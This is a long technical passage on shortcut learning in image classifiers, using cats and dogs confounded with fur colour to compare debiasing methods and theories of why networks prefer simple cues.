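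The best solution is to separate the classes completely, as ordinary training does, if λ is below 1, and to keep no information about the classes and guess if λ is above 1. Shape features and colour features get the same value in both cases, so the penalty does not favour shape over colour.

A network that classifies only by colour scores 0% on conflicting images (light cats and dark dogs), while one that guesses at random scores about 50%. A debiasing penalty can therefore raise this score a long way just by destroying information. A debiased network needs to score well above 50% on conflicting images, and also do well on ordinary ones, before we can conclude that it has learned shape.

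Reimers and colleagues identified a further problem when the confounding is only partial. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, 90% of cats are dark, and 90% of dogs are light. A perfect species detector will output "cat" for 90% of the dark animals and 10% of the light ones. Its output statistically depends on colour even though it doesn't use colour, so a penalty on that dependence pushes it away from the right answers. They proved this for a simplified case with only linear relationships.

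Their remedy was to require independence *given the label*. Among the cats alone, the features should not predict colour, and the same should hold among the dogs. A perfect species detector meets this condition, because it outputs "cat" for every cat. The revised method had the highest accuracy on seven of the eight partly confounded training sets. The researchers also ran the method without the condition to check that it was responsible. The condition raised accuracy by 4.2 points at 10% reversed colours, but by only 0.4 points at 0%.

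The argument predicts that the advantage should disappear at 0%, where every cat is dark and every dog is light. Colour doesn't vary within either class, so no features can reveal how it varies. The revised condition therefore holds automatically for every network, even one that uses only colour, whereas the older condition would require the network to discard the label. All four debiasing methods scored between 59.0% and 61.7% at 0%, slightly below the network without debiasing.

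### Methods that learn from the exceptions

Other methods change how much each training picture counts instead of changing the features. The simplest is *reweighting*. In a set of 4,950 black cats and 50 white ones, an engineer can give each white cat 99 times the weight of a black cat, so that the two groups contribute equally to the loss. Classifying by colour then produces a very high loss. Reweighting does not work if the set has no white cats, because there are no pictures to give more weight.

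*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network *f* that minimises the loss in whichever group is currently worst:

min over *f* of max over *g* of (average loss of *f* in group *g*)

Here a group is a cell of the grid, such as white cats, and the method requires a group label for each training picture. An empty cell has no average loss, so with only black cats and white dogs, the maximum is taken over only those two groups, and the colour rule classifies both perfectly.

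Nam, Cha and colleagues, in *Learning from Failure* (2020), avoid the need for colour labels by training two networks side by side. They design the first to rely on whatever is easiest to learn. Its loss is (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the labelled class and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by *p*^*q*, so pictures that the network already classifies well have more influence on it. The second network concentrates on the pictures that the first gets wrong. Each picture's weight is

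*W* = loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

Suppose the first network gives a white cat a 5% probability of being a cat, and the second gives it 50%. The cross-entropy losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the white cat's weight is 0.81. If the two networks give a black cat probabilities of 99% and 80%, its weight is only 0.04. The second network therefore learns mostly from white cats and black dogs, even though no one has identified them.

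The method assumes that the unintended cue is the easier one to learn. An engineer who wanted to detect black fur would get the wrong result, because the method would give the most weight to the pictures that the engineer considers mislabelled. The method also needs some pictures in which colour does not match the label. If colour explains every label, the first network soon makes almost no errors, and the remaining differences in weight reflect other difficulties, such as poor lighting or an odd pose.

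With some exceptions, the method works well. Lee and colleagues tested it on cats and dogs in their 2022 study, training from scratch and measuring accuracy on conflicting images only:

| Method | 80 conflicting images in training | 452 conflicting images in training |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' adversarial method | 50.9% | 74.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.7% | 84.3% |
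| Learning from Failure with a more biased first network | 81.5% | 88.6% |

The last row shows Lee and colleagues' own improvement. The first network learns a little about shape from even 80 white cats and black dogs among 8,037 ordinary pictures, so it makes fewer errors on these conflicting images and gives them less weight. Lee and colleagues remove most of them from the first network's training set but keep them in the second's, which widens the gap between the first network's errors on conflicting and ordinary images. The adversarial method, by contrast, gains less than three points from the 80 exceptions.

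One result seems to contradict the claim that the method needs exceptions. Nam and colleagues report success on photographs of people's actions in which the location predicts the action, but Lee and colleagues point out that the original training set for this task contained no conflicting images. The method probably worked because the photographs vary in how much of the location they show. Those with little background are harder for the first network to classify, so the second network learns more from them. Debiasing could work in a similar way on the cats and dogs if some of the "dark" cats were fairly pale.

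*Invariant risk minimisation* uses a different kind of variation, between *environments*, which the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* defines as subsets of the data that each come from one data-generating process. The method searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Suppose 90% of one breeder's cats are black and 90% of its dogs are white, while at a second breeder both figures are 70%. If each breeder has as many cats as dogs, a black animal is a cat 90% of the time at the first and 70% at the second, but a cat-shaped animal is always a cat. The method can reject colour because its relation to the label changes. If all the cats are black and all the dogs white at every breeder, colour is as stable as shape, so the method can't reject it however many breeders there are.

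### As the exceptions run out

These arguments concern a training set with no exceptions. Experiments on coloured handwritten digits show what happens as exceptions become rarer. Nam and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in most of the training images, then tested the networks on digits with unrelated colours. When the colours matched in 95% of the training images, Learning from Failure scored 85.4% and Group DRO 84.5%. At 99.5%, the scores fell to 63.4% and 59.7%. Both methods still did better than an ordinary network, which fell from 77.6% to 35.3%.

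Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, found a sharper drop on another version of the coloured digits. They measured accuracy in the worst group, and no method in their main comparison exceeded 74%, even with many exceptions. When the share of training images with the matching colour rose from 95% to 99%, Group DRO fell from 70.7% to 38.7% and their own method fell from 72.8% to 56.0%.

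They also emptied one of the two conflicting cells, while the other kept 10% of the images. Worst-group accuracy was then 9.7% for ordinary training, 44.1% for Group DRO and 59.6% for their method. In the cat and dog example, adding black dogs but no white cats would eliminate the colour rule but not the "both required" rule, which misclassifies every white cat.

Park and colleagues' method calculates the average difference between the features of the two colours within a class, and penalises the classifier for relying on it. It also calculates the difference between the two classes within a colour, and rewards the classifier for relying on that. If the training set includes black dogs, the method can compare them with white dogs to estimate the colour difference and with black cats to estimate the class difference. With only black cats and white dogs, it could estimate neither.

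The same researchers tested invariant risk minimisation on digits from two environments in which colour predicted the label to different degrees, and it averaged 54.8% accuracy. Their own method reached 72.6% using groups inferred by a separate algorithm, so nobody had to label the colours. However, this approach requires data in which the correlation already varies.

### Why Kim's network did better

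Kim and colleagues' results appear to refute all this. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the 10,047 dark cats and light dogs, then tested it on the competition's 12,500 test pictures. It scored 92.5% without debiasing and 96.4% with it. The correct labels for the test pictures were not public, so the researchers used the predictions of another network, which they had trained on all 25,000 labelled pictures.

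The competition pictures are a natural mix of colours, so many of them show dark cats or light dogs, as in training. The 6,738 pictures of light cats and dark dogs are a harder test. On these, the network scored 75.0% without debiasing and 90.3% with it. Removing information can't explain a score of 90.3%, since guessing would give 50%. The network must have learned a good deal about shape, and something other than the training labels must have favoured shape over colour.

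Much of the extra information probably came from pretraining. Kim and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, whose labels distinguish many kinds of object in many colours. Lee and colleagues' 2019 network had the same design and the same 10,047 training pictures but started from scratch. Before any debiasing, it scored 40.3% on reversed colours, compared with 75.0% for Kim's. The two teams' settings differed in other ways too, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

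The argument against adversarial debiasing assumed that colour has two values, dark and light, which match the two classes exactly. Kim and colleagues instead used more detailed labels, made by shrinking each picture by a factor of four and dividing the colour range into eight levels. With these labels, a black cat differs from a brown one, and a cat on a red carpet differs from a cat on grass. Colour now varies among the cats, so the penalty can discourage features that carry this detail without discouraging every feature that separates the classes.

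Even so, finer labels alone don't determine what the network learns. Every cat in this training set is dark and every dog is light, so a feature that recorded only whether the animal was dark or light would reveal no more about colour than one that recorded only its species. The penalty probably helped because the colour features that networks learn carry more detail than just dark or light, and because pretraining had already provided shape features as an alternative.

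The researchers chose to remove colour as a cue, whereas an engineer building a detector of dark fur would have penalised shape. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes somebody knows about the bias and can supply data describing it.

The 2019 study by Lee and colleagues comes closer to a counterexample, since it used neither pretraining nor colour labels. The researchers passed most training pictures through a small filter and drew new random parameters for it at every step. This scrambles colours and textures but leaves outlines largely intact. A network trained this way scored 84.4% on light cats and dark dogs, 44 points more than one trained without the filter.

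Here the choice of filter supplies the information. After scrambling, a black cat may be pale or green but is still labelled "cat", so the filter partly fills the empty cells. Choosing this filter amounts to telling the network that colour doesn't matter. The researchers acknowledge that the filter could fail on an extreme task where good and bad objects have the same shape and differ only in colour.

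The choice of transformation makes a large difference. Turning the pictures grey raised accuracy from 40.3% to 70.9%, although a grey picture still shows whether an animal is dark or light. Moderate random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation raised it only to 43.5%, presumably because they don't turn a black cat into a white one. Inverting the pixel values of half the pictures swaps dark and light, but accuracy averaged just 47.1% and varied widely between runs. A photographic negative looks unlike any ordinary photograph, so perhaps some networks learned to treat negatives as a separate case.

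Pretraining can also make a debiasing method look better than it is. In *CosFairNet*, Dwivedi, Kumari and Kurmi (2024) report 93.0% accuracy on conflicting cats and dogs when 1% of the training images conflict, and 96.5% when 5% do, compared with 48.1% and 69.9% for ordinary training. But their network was a pretrained ResNet-18, and the figures for ordinary training are the same as those Lee and colleagues obtained in 2022 with networks trained from scratch. The 45-point gain at 1% therefore combines the effects of the method and pretraining, and Kim's results suggest that the effect of pretraining could be large.

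### Information from the validation set

Engineers choose some training settings themselves, such as the size of each gradient descent step and the number of *epochs*, or passes through the training set. They usually try several combinations and keep the one that scores best on a separate *validation set*. If this set contains conflicting images, the choice of settings can favour one cue even though the network never trains on those images.

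Reimers and colleagues showed this unusually clearly with generated pictures of a cross or a square, each eight pixels by eight. In the 600 training pictures, all the crosses were green and all the squares were violet, apart from a little noise. In the test pictures, shape and colour were independent, so a rule based on colour alone would identify the shape 50% of the time. A network without debiasing averaged 81.9% on shape over 100 runs.

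This result may not mean that the network preferred shape, because the researchers had chosen the settings by training ten networks for each combination and testing them on validation pictures in which shape and colour were independent. When they repeated the experiment with colour as the intended cue, the ordinary network scored 79.1% on colour, even though the training labels still separated green crosses from violet squares.

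The reported settings for the two ordinary networks differ only in the number of epochs, which was 30 when shape was the intended cue and 100 when colour was. If the networks classified all the non-conflicting pictures correctly, the 30-epoch network followed shape on about 64% of the conflicting ones and the 100-epoch network followed colour on about 58%. Choosing between two settings supplies at most one bit of information, which is enough to select one of two rules.

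The researchers themselves warn that the choice of settings influences which cue the network uses, which can obscure the effect of a debiasing method. They also found that every debiasing method could match the ordinary network if they allowed a setting that switched the debiasing off, so they restricted the search to the ranges of settings in the original publications.

Similar leaks affect the cat and dog experiments. In their 2019 study, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images of light cats and dark dogs to choose the learning rate and batch size. The 2022 study reports each network's best test accuracy, which in effect uses the conflicting test images to decide when to stop training. The published figures therefore show what engineers can achieve when they have conflicting images. Using these images doesn't always have much effect, though. The ordinary network in the 2019 study still scored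 only 40.3%, perhaps because none of the few settings tried led it to rely mainly on shape.

An engineer who has conflicting images would often do better to train on them. In Reimers and colleagues' experiment, including about 247 conflicting images in the training set raised accuracy by 17 points, more than any of the debiasing methods did at any level of confounding.

In the 2026 *Reproducibility study*, Delzer and Bender removed this advantage on purpose. They compared five correction methods on small data sets with very strong confounding, and kept the confounding in the validation data as well. This left so few conflicting images for validation that choosing settings became unreliable. Four of the five methods also required a group label for each picture, and an automated tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the smallest ones were very small. The most consistent method was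 counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered versions of the training pictures to the training set.

### Making the missing pictures

Altering or generating pictures is an obvious way to fill an empty cell. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, do this with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. In one of their data sets, cats and dogs tend to appear with different background objects. Their method finds the animal in a picture, erases it and paints one of the other class in its place, leaving the background unchanged. It then discards poor results and retrains the classifier on the enlarged set.

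Stable Diffusion can paint a dog in a cat's usual surroundings partly because it was trained on an enormous collection of pictures. However, the method also adjusts the model to the training pictures of each class, so that it learns what a "dog" is in this dataset. If every dog in the dataset were white, the model might well learn to paint white dogs. The repainted area includes the fur, so replacing a black cat could produce just another white dog. The method is therefore better suited to confounding between an animal and its background than between an animal's shape and its colour.

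*BiasEdit* (2026) automatically searches for the unintended cue among attributes that have high mutual information with the class, then edits pictures to create images that break the link between cue and class. It assumes that a few such images already exist. In a completely confounded set, black fur would have the highest possible mutual information with the label "cat", but so would any other feature that all the cats and none of the dogs have, including those that define a cat. Somebody would still have to choose which attribute to edit.

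*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) considers the case in which nobody has identified the unintended cue in advance, but it also assumes some exceptions. In its definition of the problem, each class has a typical value of the cue, and that value may also appear in a minority of another class's pictures. Two pictures with the same value but different labels, such as a black cat and a black dog, show that the cue doesn't determine the class, but a completely confounded set contains no such pair.

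Debiasing can succeed even when no training image breaks the correlation, if a person identifies the unintended cue and the method can isolate it. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes an experiment on skin lesion pictures in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. An ordinary network learned to use the patch and failed when the correlation disappeared. The researchers then penalised the network both for relying on the patch and for treating its absence as a sign of malignancy. On pictures without the bias, the network's average accuracy equalled that of one trained on unbiased data.

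The patch is a separate object, so a network can ignore it and still use the whole lesion. But fur colour is in the same pixels as the cat's outline, ears and muzzle, so a penalty on that region would suppress the intended cue along with the unintended one.

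## Which cue does a network pick when several fit, and why?

Networks trained from scratch on dark cats and light dogs relied mostly on colour. The reason is hard to determine from pet photographs, because fur colour and body shape differ in many ways at once. Several research groups have therefore built artificial training sets where they can control each cue separately.

### Equal cues, unequal use

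Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made pictures of simple objects such as squares and ellipses. Each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these cues predicted the label perfectly. Every picture in the first class, for example, might show a small red square at a particular angle. With three classes, the cues can combine in 81 ways, but the training set contained only three of them. The researchers call this a "diagonal" set because those combinations lie on the diagonal of the full grid, as black cats and white dogs do in a two-by-two grid of colour and animal.

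They then tested each network on pictures from all the cells and scored its answers once for each cue. The score for colour is the proportion of answers that match the class indicated by the object's colour, averaged over the cells. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, so no network can score 100% for two cues.

The researchers trained a plain network with five hidden layers, a ResNet-20, and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. They trained each ten times from different random initial parameters. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The plain network and the transformer scored no better than chance for the other cues, while the ResNet-20 also relied somewhat on size, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant cue.

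In a two-class task using photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues, all three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The preference was weaker than with coloured shapes, and none of the three cues could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the familiar combinations. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. They attribute the preference for ethnicity to skin colour, which is plausible, but they did not vary skin colour separately from facial features.

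### Do short rules fill more of the parameter space?

Scimeca and colleagues' explanation starts from the number of parameter settings that produce each rule. If most of the settings that fit the training labels use colour, then training from a random starting point will probably end at one of them. Earlier theoretical work gives a reason to expect this:

P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here P(*f*) is the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce the rule *f*, *K*(*f*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, adding ten bits to *K*(*f*) makes the upper limit on P(*f*) about a thousand times lower.

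Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so the researchers estimated it by finding the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 parameters weren't enough for orientation. The full-sized ResNet-20 relied on the cues in the same order.

They also tested how stable each solution was by training a network on all the cells so that it had to use one cue, moving its parameters some distance away, and retraining it on the diagonal set. Networks that had used colour returned to colour even from far away. Networks that had used shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the distance grew.

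The evidence for the explanation is suggestive but limited. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it describes parameters drawn at random, whereas gradient descent follows a particular path. The two measures also give different orders for the middle of the ranking. The parameters of networks that used shape could be moved further before the networks switched cues than those of networks that used size, although size takes fewer parameters and the ResNet-20 relied on it more. Finally, the size of the smallest network that gradient descent can train on a cue depends on how easy the cue is to learn as well as how short its description is.

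### A weaker cue can win

In the diagonal set, every cue predicts the label perfectly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies two properties of a cue independently. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Each of their examples contained two cues, numbers that tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The intended cue had a predictivity of 0.9, so its sign matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers multiplied each cue by a scale and placed it along its own random direction in an input of 100 numbers. A larger scale made a cue more available without changing how well it predicted the label.

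When neither cue predicts the label perfectly, it is reasonable to rely somewhat on both, so they compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They measured bias as the network's reliance on the more available cue minus the optimal classifier's. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied too heavily on the more available one. If that cue's scale was large enough, networks preferred it even when its predictivity was below 0.9.

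The bias grew with the number of layers and also depended on whether the network was nonlinear. Linear models stayed close to the optimal classifier, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, produced a clear bias.

The researchers then ran a similar test with pictures and a ResNet-18. Each picture contained a circle and a square, whose colours were the two cues. When the cues were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even though it was the less predictive cue.

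This may partly explain why fur colour is such an easy cue. Colour covers almost the whole animal, while the ears and muzzle that distinguish a cat from a dog cover only a small part. The researchers found a similar effect with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour made networks more accurate on conflicting images.

### A model with two weights

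A minimal example shows how scale can determine which of two cues a model relies on when the cues always agree. A linear model has one input for shape and one for colour. The shape input is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the colour input is 2 for black and −2 for white. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The target is 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog".

Any weights fit the training pictures perfectly if the shape weight plus twice the colour weight equals 1. Shape alone works, with weights (1, 0), and so does colour alone, with weights (0, 0.5). Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends up using both cues. Each update is proportional to the inputs, so the colour weight always changes twice as much as the shape weight, and training ends at (0.2, 0.4). This is the *minimum-norm* solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

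| Picture | Shape input | Colour input | From shape | From colour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| White dog | −1 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| White cat | 1 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Black dog | −1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Colour supplies 80% of the output for a black cat, so the model labels a white cat as a dog. In general, if colour has scale *B* and shape has scale 1, colour supplies *B*²/(1 + *B*²) of the output. The scale is squared because a larger input also produces a larger weight. At a scale of 10, colour supplies 99% of the output. If the scales are equal, a white cat scores zero.

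This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models show little bias, because their cues sometimes disagreed. Adding one correctly labelled white cat to the example gives a second equation, in which the shape weight minus twice the colour weight must equal 1. Only a shape weight of 1 and a colour weight of 0 satisfy both equations, whatever the scale of colour. Hermann and colleagues had 3,200 examples and only two informative directions in the input, so the data determined the weights almost completely. In that situation, doubling a cue's scale simply halves its weight.

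They also proved that a wide linear network is unbiased, using an approximation in which the examples of each class lie close together. This result doesn't contradict the example either. Their test checks whether rescaling a cue changes the network's function, apart from its overall size. In this approximation, rescaling a cue can change only the overall size of a linear network's function, so the network always passes. With scales of 1 and 2, that function is the same rule as in the table, and it gives a white cat −0.6.

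For ReLU networks, they proved that when two cues are equally predictive, the network is always biased towards the more available one. When one cue is more predictive, the result depends on *aμ*, where *a* is the cue's scale and *μ* is the distance of its class average from zero. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28 and a predictivity of 0.7 to 0.52, so the weaker cue should win once its scale is more than about 2.4 times that of the stronger cue. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it uses a simplified formula for the network.

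### How colour uses up the error

The weights in the example are those reached at the end of training, but real networks often stop earlier or have enough parameters to fit exceptions in several ways. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how much a small training step on one picture changes the output for another. In the linear model, it is the product of the two shape inputs plus the product of the two colour inputs. For a black cat and itself, this is 1 + 4 = 5. For a black cat and a white cat, it is 1 − 4 = −3. Each step that raises the output for a black cat by 5 units lowers the output for a white cat by 3, which is why the white cat ends at −0.6.

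Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this kernel to describe learning on a whole training set. They divide the errors into independent patterns, or directions. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the error along direction *i* after time *t* is its initial size multiplied by

exp(−*ηλᵢt*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *λᵢ* is the direction's *eigenvalue*, which sets how fast the error in that direction shrinks. The formula is a good approximation for small steps.

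With only black cats and white dogs, the linear model has one direction with an eigenvalue of 5, and training removes all the error along it. The direction that would separate shape from colour has an eigenvalue of zero, so its multiplier stays at exp(0) = 1 and training never moves the weights towards shape.

Now suppose 1% of the pictures show white cats or black dogs. Averaged over the training set, the eigenvalues become about 4.97 and 0.032. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss of half the average squared error, removing 99% of the error takes about 93 steps along the fast direction and more than 14,000 along the slow one.

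After 100 steps, the weights are about (0.22, 0.38), and a white cat still scores −0.54. The model doesn't label it correctly until about 1,470 steps. The exceptions eventually move the weights to the right values, but an engineer who stopped training once most of the loss was gone would get a model that relies mainly on colour.

Lim and colleagues found that cues shared by large groups of similar pictures tend to have large eigenvalues. If most cats are dark, the direction for dark cats will have a larger eigenvalue than the one for light cats, so a network will learn it sooner. Their proof covers linear networks, but they observed similar behaviour in small ReLU networks and a ResNet-18. The kernel changes during training in ordinary networks, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

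Cross-entropy loss strengthens the advantage of whichever cue a network learns first. Each picture's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. At the start, *p* is about 0.5. Once colour alone has raised it to 0.99, the gradient is one-fiftieth of its original size, although the network may still have learned almost nothing about shape.

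Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues named this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They found that when one cue was present in every example of a class and another in only some, the common cue slowed the network's learning of the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more generally. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled. The two-weight model behaves similarly. Shape supplies half the output when the scales are equal, 20% when colour's scale is 2, and 1% when it is 10.

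They demonstrated the effect with two curved bands of points, one for each class, and a network with 500 hidden units. When the bands overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the bands slightly so that a straight vertical line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation didn't restore the curved boundary.

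Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could learn to play chess or learn to follow the arrows, and either would give the right move for every position in the book. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, it makes no errors from which it could learn chess.

### How extreme is the preference for simple cues?

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using only that cue. In the simplest case, all the positive examples lie on one side of a threshold. In a "slab" cue, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so the boundary needs several thresholds.

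Researchers trained several kinds of networks on data with one simple cue and many slab cues, each of which perfectly predicted the label. The networks relied only on the simple cue. Their answers stayed the same when the researchers shuffled all the slab cues, and even 249 slab cues didn't outweigh the simple one. Without the simple cue, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the slab cues.

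In one experiment, networks relied on a simple cue even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and every slab cue allowed 100%. They scored about 95% on new examples but between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had memorised many of the exceptions to the simple cue instead of learning the slabs.

In a more realistic test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. One class had a zero with a car, and the other had a one with a truck. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit. Replacing the vehicle had no effect on their answers, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

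Networks show a similar preference with textures. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that they learned from a few low-frequency components, which capture gradual changes across a picture, even though the many high-frequency components were more predictive.

The digit result may be less absolute than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and vehicles, treating the highest-ranked components of trained networks as their most important features. It finds that the networks generally do represent the vehicle, so a network can contain information that its final answer does not reflect.

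### Is the margin to blame?

Another explanation is that training favours solutions with a large *margin*. A picture's margin is the output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on separable data approaches the solution with the smallest weights that give every picture a margin of at least 1. A cue with a large scale has an advantage because it can reach that margin with a small weight.

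Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended cue predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut does not. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input, the intended cue, always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger but matched the label only 90% of the time. The remaining 298 were random noise.

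After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about a billionth. But when the researchers reversed the shortcut's relation to the label, so that it was right only 10% of the time, accuracy was below 40%. The model had used the shortcut for most examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. Their linear model was so biased, when Hermann and colleagues' were not, because it had hundreds of irrelevant inputs it could use to fit the exceptions.

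Their remedy is to make the margins equal. The intended cue can give every example the same margin, but the shortcut gives the exceptions a smaller one. They proved that, in their example, a linear model with equal margins and fewer inputs than training examples must use only the intended cue. Equal margins don't help when the only pictures are of black cats and white dogs, because weights of (0.2, 0.4) already give every picture a margin of 1, and so does colour alone.

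Pezeshki and colleagues' closely related remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, so that one cue can't reduce the loss to almost nothing through extremely confident answers. On digits whose colour usually matched the label in training, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% when the colours were mostly reversed. The highest possible score was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The network still learned colour, but it was less confident about it, so what it had learned about shape could change the answer. The researchers used the test data to choose the settings, so these figures show what the method can achieve rather than what an engineer should expect.

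Lim and colleagues showed that controlling the margin doesn't completely remove the preference. They proved that, as the penalty on a linear network's outputs becomes very large, the balance between cues approaches the one that squared error produces, which can still favour the shortcut.

How strongly it does so depends on how much the pictures within each group vary. Suppose 47.5% of the pictures are dark cats and 2.5% are light cats, with the same percentages for light and dark dogs. If the four group averages point in unrelated directions and have length 1, Lim and colleagues' formula gives a group's direction the weight

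*π* / (*σ*² + *π*)

where *π* is the group's share of the data and *σ*² is the variance within groups. With a variance of 1, the dark cats' direction has 13 times the weight of the light cats' direction. With a variance of 0.01, it has only 1.4 times the weight. So the preference doesn't come only from maximising the margin.

Their experiments with larger networks are less decisive. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 with cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling, and compared its answers with the true labels and with "shortcut labels". On the birds, about 83% of its answers matched the shortcut labels and 82% matched the true ones. On faces, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. These gaps are small, and a close match with the shortcut labels is unsurprising because the researchers chose those labels by looking at networks' test predictions.

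In one set of runs on cats and dogs with 5% exceptions, networks classified 94% of dark dogs correctly but labelled 77% of light cats as dogs. This is close to the "both required" rule, which labels an animal as a cat only if it is both a cat and dark. A network that doesn't use the intended rule may therefore combine cues instead of relying only on the shortcut.

### Which experiments separate the explanations?

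The two-weight model can't distinguish between the explanations, because colour's larger scale makes its weight grow faster and also reduces the weight needed for a given margin. Scimeca and colleagues' ranking can't either, since the cues that needed the fewest parameters may also be the fastest to learn.

Hermann and colleagues' changes to object size are more informative. Making a circle four times larger changes which object the network relies on but hardly changes the length of a rule such as "use the circle's colour", so description length in the ordinary sense can't explain the effect. Learning speed can explain it, because a larger object contributes more to the gradient.

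Shah and colleagues' slab results are evidence against the simplest version of the margin explanation. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the simple cue even when that cue separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the slabs do. A classifier that maximised its distance from the training examples would have used both cues. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that theorems about maximum margins in neural networks concern distances in the hidden layers, which can be large even when distances in the input are small. This makes the margin explanation consistent with the slab results, but leaves open why the hidden layers represent the simple cue so strongly.

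The result of the noisy version of the experiment is also hard to explain by description length. The simple cue gives no information about 10% of the examples, so encoding their labels takes about 0.1 bits per example averaged over the whole dataset. A rule with seven slabs needs five more thresholds than the simple rule, which is roughly 50 bits if each takes ten. A learner that minimized total description length should therefore switch to the slab rule after about 500 examples. The networks didn't switch, although they had enough data to learn the slabs perfectly when the simple cue was absent.

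*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of the description-length account that fits networks better. In this version, a network picks a longer rule that predicts better only once there is enough data, as in the earlier calculation with 100 exceptions.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits with a colour and a small watermark. They report that the cues networks used changed with the amount of data, as the theory predicted. More data could make a network more reliable by moving it from colour to the digit's shape, but could also make it less reliable by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated watermark that might not appear elsewhere.

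In this account, however, a rule's length depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues estimate it with *prequential coding*, which adds up a learner's prediction errors on new data as it trains. A rule based on a cue that the network learns quickly therefore counts as short. This makes the theory more accurate but also much closer to an explanation based on learning speed.

Learning speed explains the widest range of these results, including the effect of scale and the slow recovery when exceptions are rare. The margin also matters, particularly late in training, when a network can reduce the remaining loss by becoming more confident or by memorising exceptions. Description length helps predict which cues will be easy to learn, but only if it is measured for the network in question. No experiment here varies all three independently in a large image network.

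### The preference can change

If the order of learning matters, changing how training proceeds should change which cue the network uses. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that networks trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly, but the digit later became the dominant cue. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the bias towards colour, and using smaller batches of pictures for each update reduced it.

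Their theory predicts that updates based on the whole training set favour the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the intended cue. It assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two cues, which may not hold in general. It also defines the intended cue as one that always matches the label, but in a completely confounded set, both cues always match it.

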